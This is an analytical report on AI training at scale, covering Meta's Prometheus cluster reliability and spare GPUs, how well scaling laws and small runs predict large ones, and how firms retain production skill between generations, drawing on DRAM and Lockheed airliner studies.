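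A cooling fault can slow a whole training run even if every chip keeps working. A chip that gets too hot slows itself down, and in synchronous training all the others then wait for it. Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions in Meta's earlier job on 32,000 GPUs, but that record is a poor guide to the new racks because H100 racks did not need this cooling equipment.

Swings in power consumption were a further difficulty. GPUs draw much less power while they wait for data than while they calculate, and in a synchronous job they tend to wait at the same time. Vashishtha (2026), in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back*, notes that training Llama 3 had already made a data centre's consumption swing by tens of megawatts. At the GB200 site, Ardestani and colleagues evened out the swings by having the GPUs do meaningless arithmetic in the gaps, which slowed training by less than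 3%.

### From a thousand interruptions a day to eleven

During the first stage of the deployment, Meta had around 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs. An interruption means almost any fault that forces a job to restart from its last checkpoint, so most of them did not involve a dead GPU. Over the following year, Meta cut that rate to roughly 11. Its post appeared in October 2026, so the worst period was in 2025 or earlier.

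Eight thousand GPUs run for 192,000 GPU-hours a day, so 1,000 interruptions a day means one every 192 GPU-hours. A single job on all 8,000 GPUs would have stopped every 86 seconds, too often to train a model. The 1,000 interruptions presumably include those from many smaller jobs and tests run while engineers were bringing the machines into service. Even a job on 16 racks, or 1,152 GPUs, would have stopped every ten minutes. If each restart took five minutes, the job would have spent half its time recovering.

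This improvement seems too fast to be ordinary learning by doing. If each doubling of experience cut interruptions by 20%, a hundredfold cut would take over a million times as much experience. A few widespread defects probably caused most of the early interruptions, so repairing each one removed a large share. The unstable NVLink connections are an obvious candidate, although the published figures don't break interruptions down by cause.

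Meta monitored the links continuously and stress-tested complete racks before training to find weak connections. Firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware, also needed repairs. Lee and colleagues report that later changes, including firmware fixes, increased the GPU-hours between interruptions from about 47,000 for Muse Wonder to more than 54,000.

Faults are harder to diagnose on machines like these because the chips, links, cooling and software depend on one another. Vashishtha, an engineer who manages firmware updates for a large fleet of AI chips, says that a poor cable can look like a software hang, and a dip in power can look like a failing chip. Similarly, at Reflection AI, a bug in a version of NCCL kept network card failures from registering as errors, so the job hung until a watchdog program killed it.

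### Eight spare GPUs in every rack

Meta's most expensive fix was to use only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each group and keep the other eight ready as replacements. When a working GPU fails, a spare takes over. The job still has to stop, but for much less time than if the engineers had to find another complete rack.

Suppose that 1% of GPUs are out of order, independently of one another. A rack that needs all 72 would be usable only about 48% of the time (0.99⁷²). Three spares would raise this to over 99%, so individual GPU failures alone hardly justify eight spares. But engineers often have to remove everything on a circuit board or tray at once. A standard tray has four GPUs, so eight spares cover the loss of two trays. Eight spares also leave 64 GPUs for the model, which is convenient because engineers can halve 64 repeatedly when they divide a model among the GPUs.

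ByteDance could keep just 0.4% of its servers as spares because a spare could replace any server in the job. At Prometheus, a GPU in one rack has no NVLink connection to the GPUs in another, so it can't replace one there. Each NVLink group therefore needs its own eight spares, even though most groups won't need all eight at once. This need follows from the size of the group, and Meta's earlier skill at replacing servers could do little to reduce it.

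Meta also trains several copies of the model at once, as in its earlier test on 98,000 H100-era GPUs [sic].

### What the idle chips cost

Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) estimates that the Prometheus cluster has as much computing power as 536,000 H100s and a capital cost of $17.8 billion. Ardestani and colleagues expected a GB200 to do about 2.4 times the work of an H100, which would put Prometheus at around 220,000 GPUs. If eight of every 72 (11%) were idle or broken, that would be about 25,000 GPUs, and the same share of the capital cost would be about $2 billion. Both figures are rough, since they rest on satellite images and assumptions about the chips, and the capital cost may include much more than GPUs.

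Meta's goodput figures, over 85% for pre-training Muse Wonder and over 90% for reinforcement learning, may also exclude the idle GPUs. If they count only the 64 working GPUs in each group of 72, then about 76% (0.85 × 64/72) of the GPU time Meta paid for advanced pre-training. The job on 32,000 GPUs had a goodput of 95–97%.

The new chips were still worth having. Electricity limits the size of a site, and Ardestani and colleagues calculated that a 150-megawatt site would do 1.9 times as much training with GB200s as with H100s. Adjusting for 76% productive time instead of 96% reduces the advantage to about 1.5 times. A company can therefore lose much of its operating skill in a change of chips and still get more training done with the same amount of power.

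### Meta's record on one measure

Measuring GPU-hours between interruptions makes the old and new clusters comparable. For figures given as a daily rate per 8,000 GPUs, this is 192,000 (8,000 GPUs times 24 hours) divided by the rate. The 32,000-GPU job's rate is given per 1,000 servers, which is the same as per 8,000 GPUs because each server has eight.

| Meta's training | Interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs | GPU-hours between interruptions |
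|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2024 | 3.8 | 51,000 |
| Later job on about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 | 83,000 |
| Prometheus, first stage | about 1,000 | 190 |
| Prometheus, about a year later | about 11 | 17,500 |
| Muse Wonder runs | 4.1 | 47,000 |
| Prometheus after further fixes | under 3.6 | over 54,000 |
| Meta's target | 2 | about 100,000 |

Meta's training runs became more reliable as it gained experience with the H100. Reliability fell sharply when Meta moved to the new platform, then recovered quickly. By October 2026, it was higher than it had been for Llama 3 but still about a third lower than for the 32,000-GPU job.

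Timing partly explains the size of the collapse. The Llama 3 figure comes from the middle of a training run, after engineers had dealt with the H100's early faults, while the figure of 190 comes from machines that were barely in service. A fair comparison would use the H100's first weeks at Meta. Converge Digest reports that Meta had once reduced daily interruptions "from hundreds to under 2%". The units don't match, so the improvement is impossible to calculate, but the older machines apparently had a bad start too.

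Even Meta's own definitions of an interruption may differ between figures. The Llama 3 count leaves out 47 planned stops, and including them lowers the result to about 46,000, slightly below Muse Wonder's. The count for the 32,000-GPU job includes 42 maintenance stops, and removing them raises its result to about 89,000. The Muse Wonder figure combines pre-training with reinforcement learning, which tolerates faults better.

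The definition of an interruption matters more when a job uses replicas. If one copy of the model fails and the others only repeat a step, Meta might not count an interruption, because the whole job did not return to a checkpoint. Its figure would then improve even if hardware faults were just as frequent. This could help explain why Muse Wonder's 47,000 is so much better than the 17,500 implied by 11 interruptions a day. The gap could also arise because the lower figure covers the whole cluster, including newly installed racks, while Muse Wonder ran on the best racks.

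The runs could also reasonably be compared by work done instead of GPU-hours. If a GB200 does 2.4 times as much work as an H100, Muse Wonder's 47,000 GPU-hours equal about 113,000 H100-hours, more than the 32,000-GPU job completed between interruptions. By that measure Meta has fully recovered, although the 2.4 figure comes from a projection and Muse Wonder may have used a mixture of chips.

### Meta's learning and Nvidia's

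Some of the improvement would have happened at any company that bought the same racks and waited. Nvidia and its suppliers were also learning, and each fix they made to a design or its firmware could reach every customer.

The best independent evidence of this is in *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, SemiAnalysis, July 2026). The article reports that the backplane of Nvidia's standard rack, the dense copper wiring that connects its 72 GPUs, was unreliable at first and has since become much more mature. It gives no failure rates. If other buyers also had trouble with the standard rack, poor engineering alone does not explain Meta's bad start.

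Instead of the standard rack, Meta bought its own version, called Ariel, which split the 72 GPUs between two racks joined by cables. According to Ma and colleagues, Meta wrongly expected this to be more stable than running everything through one backplane. The cables between racks caused their own reliability problems, and the design needed twice as many switches. Ma and colleagues calculate that Ariel cost 14% more to own and run than the standard version. Meta was Ariel's only customer, and it returned to the standard configuration for the GB300.

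Meta's engineers explain the choice differently. Ardestani and colleagues say the main reason was to give each GPU 100 gigabytes a second of network bandwidth instead of 50. Each GPU needed its own processor to handle the extra connections, which left room for only 36 GPUs per rack. Ma and colleagues think Meta wanted the additional processors for the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Meta may well have had all of these motives. The SemiAnalysis article is openly hostile to Meta's infrastructure managers and names few sources, but Meta's return to the standard design supports the article's main point.

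If Ariel was a mistake, Meta caused part of the early trouble at Prometheus, and adding standard GB300 racks may explain part of the later recovery. The average over the whole cluster would improve as those racks arrived, even if the Ariel racks got no better. Meta's experience may have encouraged the mistake, since a company less confident in its own hardware designs would probably have bought what Nvidia recommended. Ma and colleagues describe a similar earlier case, in which Meta added storage to its H100 servers for checkpoints and the model developers hardly used it.

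A good decision was difficult because, as Ardestani and colleagues note, data-centre planners have to commit themselves 6 to 12 months before a new chip is generally available, with only limited data from the manufacturer. Ardestani's team planned for a limit of 960 watts per GPU, and measurements on the finished cluster let them raise it to 1,020 watts, which made training 2–3% faster. Their methods for planning power carried over to a chip they had not yet used, but Meta's guess about which cables would fail did not.

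Even repairs that come from Nvidia depend on the customer's skill. The customer has to install a firmware fix on every affected machine, and a faulty update can create new problems. At Vashishtha's company, engineers test an update by installing and removing it 20 times over four days, then take about two weeks to roll it out to the whole fleet. One update lowered the chips' power limit as intended and passed the tests on individual parts, but it made a standard training benchmark run 5% slower. Meta (2024) had already stressed careful updates and consistent machines in describing how it maintained its older clusters. Nearly all of this knowledge probably still applied to the new chips, because it does not depend on how a particular chip fails.

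Nobody has published enough data to show how much of the recovery was due to Meta and how much to Nvidia. That would take another large customer's figures for the same racks over the same period. Meta's next platform may offer a partial test. Lee and colleagues say that racks with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips will arrive soon, again with 72 GPUs in each NVLink group. If these racks run for far more than 190 GPU-hours between interruptions from the start, much of what Meta and Nvidia learned from Blackwell applies to racks of this kind, not only to one generation of chips.

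## How far small runs predict large ones

A company's knowledge of the faults in one generation of chips can lose much of its value when the next generation arrives. Knowledge about the model is easier to apply at a larger scale, because engineers can train small versions cheaply and extrapolate from them. These extrapolations have predicted the loss of large models well, but they have been less reliable in predicting what the models can do and whether a large run will stay stable.

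### The formula and a worked example

The best-known scaling law comes from a 2022 DeepMind paper about a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain at any scale, since even a perfect model could not always predict the next word. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. Engineers train small models of several sizes on different amounts of data and find the values of E, A, B, α and β that best fit the results. They then put the planned run's N and D into the formula to predict its loss.

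DeepMind's values were roughly E = 1.69, A = 406, α = 0.34, B = 411 and β = 0.28, which give these results:

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from model size | Loss from data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.91 |

Each row takes 100 times as much computation as the one above. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.45 and the second by only 0.22. Adding parameters alone helps less. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on only 20 billion tokens would have a loss of 2.39.

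OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 is the most famous of this kind. The 2023 GPT-4 technical report says that OpenAI predicted the model's final loss shortly after the run began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation and no results from the run itself. The formula depended only on total computation. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, so the later doubt about copied public code in that test set could also apply to this forecast.

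Companies can choose which forecasts to publish after they know the results. Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs as they happen, avoids this by announcing its forecasts in advance. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters, based on runs with a 300th of the computation. The final loss was within 0.2% of the prediction. Most of the loss is the fixed part E, so a small percentage error can mean a larger difference in performance. But by DeepMind's values, lowering the loss of a model this size by 0.2% would take only about 9% more computation, so the forecast was still very good.

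Marin later tried the same with a mixture-of-experts model of 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the project predicted a loss of 2.252 and that the actual loss was slightly lower.

Predicting the whole loss curve would also help engineers tell early in a run whether it is on course. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) predict it in *Universal scaling law*, using the finding that the curves of small and large models have almost the same shape after rescaling, provided that the number of tokens per parameter and certain training settings follow fixed rules. From models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters, they predicted the curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% throughout. This was a short extrapolation, to about three times the computation of the largest model used in the fit.

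### What the formula leaves out

An accurate forecast of the loss can leave abilities uncertain, as with GPT-4.5. Suppose three models of increasing size give the right answer to a multiple-choice question probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30%, while one wrong answer stays at 35%. All three get the question wrong, although the probability of the right answer is rising steadily. Marin found that scores on several standard tests stayed near chance below about 10²¹ operations, roughly eight times the computation for the smallest model in the table. Marin therefore predicts the probability of the right answer, then converts it into a test score using a curve fitted to a separate group of models.

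OpenAI successfully predicted GPT-4's results on part of a programming test from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation, but acknowledged that other abilities were harder to predict. A single loss figure also averages over very different subjects. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) shows that extra computation helps some fields of knowledge more than others, so a model can match its overall forecast and still perform disappointingly on the tasks its developer cares about.

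The constants also apply only to one model design and data mixture. A new design that lowered A by 20% but also lowered α from 0.34 to 0.33 would do better than the old one in every test below about 5 billion parameters and worse in every larger one. Engineers who tested it at only one small size would choose the wrong design for a large run.

A scaling ladder reduces this risk because it shows how the advantage changes with size. Microsoft AI (2026) made such testing central to pre-training its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, a set of notes on Microsoft's report, explains that the best data mixture can also change with scale. Microsoft tested most of its designs with 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter but used 500 to 1,000 in the main training, so the ladder did not test whether its results would hold for much longer training. Behemoth's developers reportedly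 managed their ladders poorly, but even a well-managed ladder has gaps like this.

The formula can't predict bugs either, particularly those in code that small runs don't use. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, ran into one while training SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. Its *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) traces the problem to a bug in the code for tensor parallelism, which divides each layer of a model among several GPUs. Each GPU should have used a different random seed to set the starting values of its part, but *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) explains that they all used the same one, so the parts could begin as copies of one another. A test model that fits on one GPU doesn't need tensor parallelism, so it would never have triggered the bug. The engineers noticed the problem after a trillion tokens because the model was weaker than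 expected, and they had to start again.

### Carrying the learning rate upward

The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the parameters. Training is slow if the rate is too low and can collapse if it is too high. Engineers can try dozens of rates on a small model but not on a large one, so they need a rule for calculating the large model's rate from the best rate for the small model.

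The best learning rate usually changes with a model's width n, the number of values each layer passes to the next. Each output of a layer is a sum of n such values, each multiplied by a parameter. The parameters start out random, so many terms cancel and the sum's typical size grows only with √n. Training updates do not cancel, because they all push the output in the direction that reduces the error. AdamW, the most common optimizer, also moves every parameter by roughly the learning rate, however small its gradient. The total change in the output therefore grows in proportion to n. At the same learning rate, a model 16 times as wide changes its outputs about 16 times as much in each step, which may be enough to make training collapse.

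Yang and colleagues proposed a solution called muP in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). It divides the learning rate of these layers by the increase in width. If the best rate at a width of 256 is 0.01, the rate at 4,096 is

0.01 × 256/4,096 = 0.000625

The full method also adjusts some starting values and the scaling inside the attention layers. Engineers can then find the best setting on a narrow model and apply it to a wide one. Meta's MetaP served a similar purpose for Llama 4.

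Wortsman, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested muP independently in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023). muP kept the best learning rate constant as models got wider, but it did not lower the loss or make the models more tolerant of a badly chosen rate. At high rates, the models still needed a separate fix to stay stable.

Larger runs train for longer as well as using wider models. Bu and colleagues recommend making the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so a run with 16 times as many steps uses a quarter of the rate. They report that Microsoft confirmed this rule on models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters. For its Delphi models, Marin instead made the rate inversely proportional to the number of tokens raised to the power 0.3. Engineers evidently have workable rules for longer runs but have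 not settled on one.

Results from small batches may not hold for larger ones. At Argonne, Foreman compared AdamW with a newer optimizer, mano, on a model with 2 billion parameters. Mano reached a lower loss with small batches, 3.63 against 3.80. AdamW did better when the batches were eight times as large, 2.71 against 2.88, because the engineers had tuned mano's learning rate only for the small batches. A common rule is to raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, but following it on Argonne's 80-billion-parameter model made a run fail at step 7 instead of step 29.

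### Making small models fail on purpose

Wortsman and colleagues wanted to study the instabilities of large models without the expense of training them, so they trained models with between a few million and a few billion parameters at seven learning rates, from 0.0003 to 0.3. For each size, they averaged over the learning rates how much worse the final loss was than at the best rate, counting a failed run as no better than an untrained model. A larger average means that the final loss is more sensitive to the learning rate.

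"Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities" reproduced two known problems of large models in small ones by raising the learning rate. One was in the attention layers, which score every earlier token and then convert the scores into percentages. Two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 receive 73% and 27% of the attention. If the scores grow to 20 and 10, the first token receives more than 99.99%, and the layer can hardly learn from the other. The scores come from multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys, so doubling both makes the scores four times as large.

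The standard remedy, QK-Norm, rescales the queries and keys before they are multiplied. With it, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3. The other problem was that the scores the model gives to possible next tokens drifted towards very large negative values late in training. A small penalty for this drift, called z-loss, solved it. Both remedies came from work on large models and worked equally well on small ones.

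The researchers also predicted a failure before it happened. Every run in which the largest attention score exceeded about 10,000 had collapsed. They plotted this score against model size and extrapolated the curve, which suggested that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed that threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained such a model without QK-Norm, and it collapsed. Its measured score was also close to the predicted one.

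Another warning sign was that gradients shrank as models grew. AdamW divides each gradient by its typical recent size plus a tiny constant, normally 10⁻⁸, which prevents division by zero. When gradients shrink to about 10⁻⁸, the constant cuts the update by about half. Lowering the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the 4.8-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek's far larger 2026 models used 10⁻²⁰.

These experiments show that small models can reveal some problems of large ones if engineers push them hard enough and measure more than the loss. But Wortsman and colleagues studied slow collapses, not sudden jumps in the loss. Their models also became more sensitive to the learning rate as they grew, even with QK-Norm, and adding layers increased this sensitivity faster than widening them did.

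A short test can mislead even when it uses the full-size model. Before their longer 80-billion-parameter runs, Argonne's engineers ran short tests at that size to find a safe learning rate for each optimizer. The Mano optimizer seemed to have the widest safety margin, but in the longer runs it failed first, at step 5.

### Loss spikes and the OPT-175B logbook

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss during training. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a mixture-of-experts model with about 300 billion parameters, says spikes often come from an unlucky combination of particular data and optimizer state. Faulty hardware can also cause them. Short spikes usually do little harm, but long ones can damage the model. In a mixture of experts, long spikes can also upset the balance between experts, which makes training even less stable.

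AdamW's records of past gradients are one likely cause of the spikes. Suppose a parameter's gradients have long been about the same size, and then one is 100 times as large. If the optimizer averages squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000 steps, the average adjusts too slowly, and the parameter moves more than three times as far as usual. The parameter moves only half as far as usual if the optimizer averages over about 20 steps, because the average rises quickly. Wortsman and colleagues cite several studies in which averaging over fewer steps removed the spikes.

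Meta trained OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, between November 2021 and January 2022. It released the model with the engineers' logbook, an early public record of such problems. According to Foreman, the run used about 1,000 A100 chips for two months and needed 35 manual restarts and more than 100 replacement servers. Hardware failures caused many of the interruptions, but the loss also diverged repeatedly. When it did, the engineers typically went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate. They also lowered the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3.

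Other developers had similar trouble at about the same time. Foreman lists frequent loss spikes for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model by an international group of researchers, and worsening spikes for the Chinese model GLM-130B. Since three separate groups ran into trouble at around this size, inexperience at Meta alone is not a good explanation. Going back to a checkpoint let a run continue but did not help explain why it had become unstable, so the engineers could not be sure that the next, larger run would be any better.

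### Smooth runs before DeepSeek-V4

By the mid-2020s, some developers reported much smoother training. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024. The company reported that the run recovered from any loss spikes and that engineers never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. In 2025 Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, reported that it had trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without any loss spikes.

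Kimi K2's developers found the main danger in advance, in a test model with 53 billion parameters. They trained it with Muon, a newer optimizer than AdamW, and its attention scores quickly rose above 1,000. They therefore added a rule that shrinks the parameters that produce the queries and keys whenever a score exceeds 100. This is strong evidence that smaller runs are useful, although the test model was as large as many developers' final models.

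DeepSeek's next models trained less smoothly, despite the company's experience with V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports "notable instability challenges" in training Flash (284 billion parameters) and Pro (1.6 trillion). Going back to an earlier checkpoint stopped the loss spikes only for a while. DeepSeek's engineers found that the spikes always accompanied extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and that the routing of tokens to experts seemed to amplify them.

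They found two remedies. One, called Anticipatory Routing, chooses the experts using a copy of the parameters from several steps earlier, while the model does its other calculations with the current parameters. A bad update therefore doesn't immediately affect the next routing decision. The method makes training about 20% slower, so the software uses it only after detecting a spike. The software then goes back a short way, trains with the older routing choices for a while and returns to normal. If the method ran for 5% of the time, it would slow the whole run by about 1%.

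The other remedy limits extreme values directly. Each expert multiplies pairs of numbers, so two values of 100 would produce 10,000. DeepSeek capped both at 10, which keeps the product to about 100 at most. It used this cap throughout training for both models and saw no loss of performance. The company says it does not yet fully understand why either remedy works.

Size may not be the main reason for the instability, although DeepSeek presents instability as a general difficulty of trillion-parameter models. By the usual formula, Pro needed only about three times as much computation as V3. DeepSeek had also changed the attention layers, the optimizer, the scoring of experts and the connections between layers since V3. It used the cap on Flash as well, even though Flash is smaller than V3. The new design may therefore have caused some of the trouble, but DeepSeek does not report how often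 each model had spikes.

Tests on small models can miss a weakness that appears in deeper ones, as the new connections between layers show. DeepSeek found that an earlier version of these connections often became unstable when a model had many layers. If each layer made a signal just 5% stronger, ten layers would make it 1.6 times as strong, but Pro's 61 layers would make it almost 20 times as strong. DeepSeek prevented this by restricting the connections mathematically so that they could not amplify the signal. Tests on shallow models alone might not have shown the need for this restriction.

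### Marin's 32-billion-parameter run

The Marin project published an unusually full record of a training run that went wrong. In 2025 it was training a 32-billion-parameter model, mostly using the recipe that had worked for an 8-billion-parameter one. A 70-billion-parameter trial had also been stable. The hardware caused little trouble. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) describes recovery from interruptions as "nearly automatic", though Google supplied the chips and had an interest in describing them favorably.

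The loss spiked far more often than in the smaller model, but it recovered quickly each time. It was also much lower than in earlier Marin models for the same amount of computation. Marin found this reassuring, even though the data and batch size had changed. Some outside researchers warned that the run would fail, and others thought the spikes were acceptable.

The engineers tried to suppress the spikes anyway. At about step 56,000 they cut the maximum gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2. Later they limited unusually large parameter updates and skipped the worst ones. These measures made the spikes milder at best, and the engineers accidentally turned off one of the measures for several thousand steps. By step 80,000 the spikes had become unavoidable. Rebuilding the optimizer's records helped for a few thousand steps, and switching to Muon only delayed the spikes.

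Marin's engineers finally added QK-Norm, keeping the parameters they had already trained. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or 300 steps, and the spikes disappeared. Wortsman and colleagues had tested the same kind of remedy on small models two years earlier, and the engineers had considered using QK-Norm from the start. They admitted to "some hubris from our 8B experience", since the smaller model had been stable without it. They also knew that Meta had apparently trained much larger Llama 3 models without it.

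In this case, experience at the smaller scale made the engineers overconfident. Testing high learning rates on the 8-billion-parameter model might have shown how small its safety margin was. The 70-billion-parameter trial was stable, so size alone probably doesn't explain the problem, though the trial may have been too short for it to appear.

Marin's most wasteful mistakes were in the data for its final training phase. The data accidentally included the answers to a mathematics test, but in a different format from the one Marin used for testing, so the model's score was unusually low instead of suspiciously high. Near step 190,000, the training loss also shifted permanently while the loss on unseen text stayed the same. The engineers concluded that a simple shuffling method had placed related documents too close together. They discarded the phase and repeated it with cleaner data and a better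 shuffle. The discarded phase had used 1.07 trillion tokens, compared with about 0.02 trillion for the failed attempts to stop the loss spikes. In the repeated phase, the mathematics score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%.

### Predictable loss and unpredictable failures

The forecasts for GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and Beam support the view that experience carries over well, because a large model's loss can be predicted from the losses of small ones. Marin's forecasts are stronger evidence because the project published them in advance. But Marin's largest test used 10²³ operations, about a 500th of Behemoth's estimated total. For the largest models, outsiders still have to rely on what companies choose to publish.

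The other view is that small runs do not show the important failures. SmolLM3's bug is a clear example, since it was in software that a small enough model does not need. Argonne's collapse at 80 billion parameters is another, because it depended on the model's width. DeepSeek-V4 also supports this view, although its design was also new, so the effect of size is uncertain.

Both views can be correct because a scaling law describes healthy runs but doesn't predict how likely a run is to stay healthy. It still helps engineers recognise an unhealthy run if the fault affects the loss. Behemoth's alleged routing leak would have made its loss look better than it should, and Marin's loss looked excellent while the run was becoming unstable.

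Some unexpected failures can be foreseen, so the pessimistic view also goes too far if it treats them all as unforeseeable. Kimi K2's developers found their problem with a smaller model, and Marin's engineers could have avoided theirs with a known remedy. In both cases the useful knowledge was about attention scores and how to control them, which a loss forecast does not include. A company that brings only a recipe and a loss curve to a larger run will therefore lose more of what it learned than one that also knows how close its smaller models came to failing.

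## Whether a firm keeps its skill between large runs

Companies often go a year or more between their largest training runs. In that time people leave, priorities change, and engineers rewrite much of the software. Nobody has measured how much skill an AI company loses in such a gap. Economists have measured similar losses in factories, where they can count hours of labour or faulty products.

### Memory chips from one generation to the next

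*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) comes closest to measuring the share of skill that transfers. It covers dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold a computer's working data. Every few years, manufacturers introduced a new generation that stored four times as much as the last, and they had to learn how to make it. Early in a generation's production, as much as 90% of the output could be faulty, but with practice that could fall below 10%.

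The quarterly data cover 32 firms and seven generations from 1974 to 1992. Production costs were not available, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares. In their model, a firm with a larger market share sets its price further above its cost. They assumed that a 1% rise in price cuts demand by 1.8%, so a firm with 18% of the market has a cost equal to 1 − 0.18/1.8 = 90% of its price. These estimated costs fell by an average of 20% with each doubling of experience.

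Irwin and Klenow then let experience with the previous generation of chips count towards experience with the new one, with a weight that works much like the transfer share t. A weight of 1 would mean that a firm learned as much from making an old chip as from making a new one.

| New chip | Previous chip | Weight of earlier experience |
|---|---|---|
| 16K | 4K | 0.36 |
| 16K, 5-volt version | 16K | about 0 |
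| 64K | 16K | 0.31, but too imprecise to distinguish from 0 |
| 256K | 64K | 0 |
| 1M | 256K | 0.13 |
| 4M | 1M | 0 |
| 16M | 4M | 0 |

Only two of the seven weights are both large enough to matter and clearly above zero. Even those are uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the weight of 0.36 runs from about 0.17 to 0.55. The market's history also suggests that experience carried over only to a limited extent between generations, since seven firms with no DRAM experience successfully entered at the 64K generation while five older producers left.

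A transfer share of 0.13 would still be useful. In the earlier example of a firm with 63 units of experience, full carry-over cut the cost to 26% of a beginner's. A transfer share of 0.36 would cut it to 36%, and a share of 0.13 would cut it to 49%.

The zeros may also understate what the firms kept. The model gives each firm its own constant cost advantage or disadvantage, partly to allow for earlier research. If a firm was good at launching new chips, that skill could show up in this constant instead of in the weight. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found more carry-over in a related product, EPROMs, which are memory chips that keep their contents without power. It described learning between generations as "pervasive".

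DRAM resembles AI training in that each generation is a new design that needs new methods, and the old one is soon obsolete. But a chip maker produces millions of units of each generation, and what it learns from making them eventually far outweighs what it brought from the last one. An AI company may make only one full-sized run before it changes the design or the cluster, so it depends far more on what it brought from earlier runs and on its rehearsals. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of DRAM makers, found that learning was strongest at the beginning of a product's life, which is the only part of the learning curve an AI company reaches at full scale.

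### Lockheed's forgotten airliners

Airliners are a better comparison for training runs in some ways, because each one takes months to build, a company makes few of them, and customers want changes. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStars between 1970 and 1984. For *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) obtained the labour hours for almost every one.

The labor hours Lockheed needed to build each plane followed an ordinary learning curve for the first 112 planes. Plane 112 took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose to a second peak at plane 181, which Lockheed completed in March 1980. A standard learning curve can't explain this rise, because it predicts hours from a firm's total past output, which never goes down.

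Benkard argues that Lockheed lost production skill it had already gained. Demand for airliners was unstable in the 1970s, and Lockheed's output varied from 4 to 42 planes a year. When output fell, the company laid off workers, and it often could not get the same people back when orders recovered. Its contract with the machinists' union made the problem worse by letting senior workers claim better jobs as they opened up and displace junior workers during layoffs. One opening could therefore move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work.

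To allow for forgetting, Benkard let experience shrink every month before adding the planes built in that month:

E(this month) = δ × E(last month) + planes built last month

If δ = 1, nothing is forgotten and E is total output. The value that best fitted the data was 0.96, a loss of 4% a month. At that rate, Lockheed kept about 61% of its experience after one year (0.96¹² ≈ 0.61) and would have kept 38% after two.

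Some of the increase in hours came instead from a new variant, the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors. Lockheed began making it in 1978 on the same production line. Benkard estimated that only about 70% of experience carried over between the variant and the older models. Each doubling of experience cut labour by about 35% (an exponent of 0.63), so the first L-1011-500 needed 0.70^(−0.63) = 1.25 times as much labour as another plane of the old type would have. If Lockheed had gone on making both types in equal numbers, each would have continued to need about 11% more labour than if it had made only one type.

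A much larger share of skill carried over here than for memory chips, as one would expect when the design change was a shorter fuselage. The conditions for transfer were also the best possible, with the same workers in the same buildings. Benkard treats 70% as an upper limit on what would carry over to a completely different aircraft.

The timing of production matters too. Benkard calculated that if Lockheed had built a single model at a steady 20 planes a year, each plane would have taken an average of 374,000 hours. Building the same number of planes at 40 a year would have reduced the average to 325,000 hours, or 13% less, because the company would have lost less of its experience between planes. An AI company that makes its large runs close together should have a similar advantage.

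Other researchers doubt that organisations forget so quickly. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used US National Archives records on wartime cargo ships, one of the best-known cases, and found much less forgetting than earlier studies had. Another study, described in the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem*, examined the cost of building L-1011 and MD-80 airliners in the months around strikes. At both companies, costs rose slightly and then quickly returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had stayed in practice by working on the production line during the strikes.

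Staff turnover may explain part of the difference between the strike evidence and Benkard's findings. After a strike, the same workers normally come back within months, whereas Lockheed lost many of its people for good in the mid-1970s. Together, the studies suggest that a pause does less damage when the staff return. Benkard also doubts that forgetting matters in every industry. When the study came out, economists had documented it only in aircraft, ships and service franchises, all of which depend on individual workers and have high turnover.

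AI training also depends on individuals, but much of the work, such as restarting a crashed job, is done by code that remains available between runs. That code can become outdated, and OpenAI could not train GPT-4.5 with the software it had used for GPT-4. This problem is more like switching to a new aircraft type than forgetting, and keeping the old staff does not prevent it.

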